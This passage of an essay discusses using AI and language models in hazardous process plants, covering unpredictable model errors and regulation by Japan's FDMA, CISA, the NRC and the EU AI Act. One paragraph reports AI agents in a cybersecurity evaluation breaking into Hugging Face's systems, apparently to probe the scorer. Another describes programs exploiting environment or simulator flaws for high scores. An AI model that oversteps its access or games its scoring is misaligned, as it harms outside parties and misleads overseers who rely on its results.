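Moerdijk is a harder test because, according to the plant's own documents, the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. A model that relied on those documents would have repeated the mistake, but it would have been useless if it treated every document as unreliable. A good outside engineer might have asked when anyone had last tested the catalyst. A model might have generated the same question, and broad knowledge makes that more likely but does not guarantee it.

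Broad knowledge probably makes narrow responses rarer, but the ones that remain are harder to predict. Suppose a fixed rule gives the wrong response in one of the 320 combinations of fault and batch stage in the earlier example. It fails there every time, so a team that examines that combination can find the flaw and remove it. Now suppose a language model errs a tenth as often, but its errors depend on how someone words the report or which other alarms are active. The model is safer on average, but one correct answer for a combination doesn't show that it will answer correctly the next time that combination occurs. Engineers can't design a safeguard for each of its errors, so they have to rely on protection that works whatever the cause, such as a relief valve or a high-level trip.

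This favours using language models for advice that people can check, such as pointing out conflicting instrument readings. Even advice can do harm. Williams and Yampolskiy note that conflicting pressure gauges added to the confusion at Three Mile Island, and argue that an AI that reports only that something has malfunctioned is easier to deal with than one that gives a misleading explanation. A language model's explanation can be fluent even when it is wrong. The model would be more useful if it named the readings behind its conclusion, so that the operator could check them.

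A different danger arises when such a model has a goal and the means to pursue it, because the steps it plans may cause harm without malice. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. This danger is closer to Wiener's broom than to his driver with slow senses, and an accurate sensor would not prevent it.

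The two kinds of harm can overlap in a learned controller. Williams and Yampolskiy observe that a program that gets an impossibly high score by exploiting a flaw in its environment doesn't "know" that it is breaking the rules. A column controller could do this on a small scale, for example by exploiting a simulator error that made some valve movement appear to have no drawback. But it can act only through its valves and cannot look for other means.

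### Rules for AI in hazardous plants

Japan has some of the most specific guidance. FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* sets out a method for assessing AI in plant safety, with seven worked examples. The revision also clarifies how such an assessment relates to traditional methods such as HAZOP. The method translates what a plant needs into requirements that engineers can test on the program's output:

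| System | What the plant needs to avoid | Requirement on the output |
|---|---|---|
| JGC's corrosion predictor | Pipes corroding faster than predicted | Keep errors that overstate the remaining thickness to a minimum |
| Controller by ENEOS and Preferred Networks | Exceeding the equipment's design limits | Keep commands within the safe range |
| The column at Yokkaichi | Exceeding the equipment's safe operating limits | Keep settings within the matching range |

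The first row contains a judgement about which mistake matters more. Replacing a good pipe too early wastes money, but replacing a bad one too late may kill someone, so the designers penalize the two errors differently. The program doesn't need to understand why, because people can set the priority in advance, as with the inverters at Forsmark.

The guidance calls for safety systems such as interlocks to be independent of the learned program. This is its most valuable requirement because it protects against hazards missing from the table, as long as they eventually affect something a trip can measure.

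In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies abroad published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical equipment. They advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions there. This advice is justified even if a model makes fewer errors than a person, because the model's errors are unpredictable and a safety system has to work in the situations that are hardest to test. The advice leaves room for using a model to help an operator find a fault, but an operator who follows the model without checking has in effect let it make the decision.

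The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission grades AI by how much of the decision the machine makes, from offering insight to acting with no human involvement, and expects to review the higher levels more closely. The Yokkaichi system moved up that scale when operators stopped typing in the settings. The scale is useful but leaves out what kept the column safe. A program that moves valves in a plant with a good independent automatic shutdown system may be less dangerous than one that only advises an operator with no other source of information.

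The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep logs, allow effective human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

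Much will depend on what counts as a safety component, which the Act defines as a part that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. A program that only saves steam in a heating plant has no safety function, and its owner could argue that its failure endangers nobody because a separate trip would stop the boiler. That argument is reasonable if the trip has its own sensor and someone tests the trip regularly. If the trip shares a sensor with the program, the owner should have to treat the program as a safety component.
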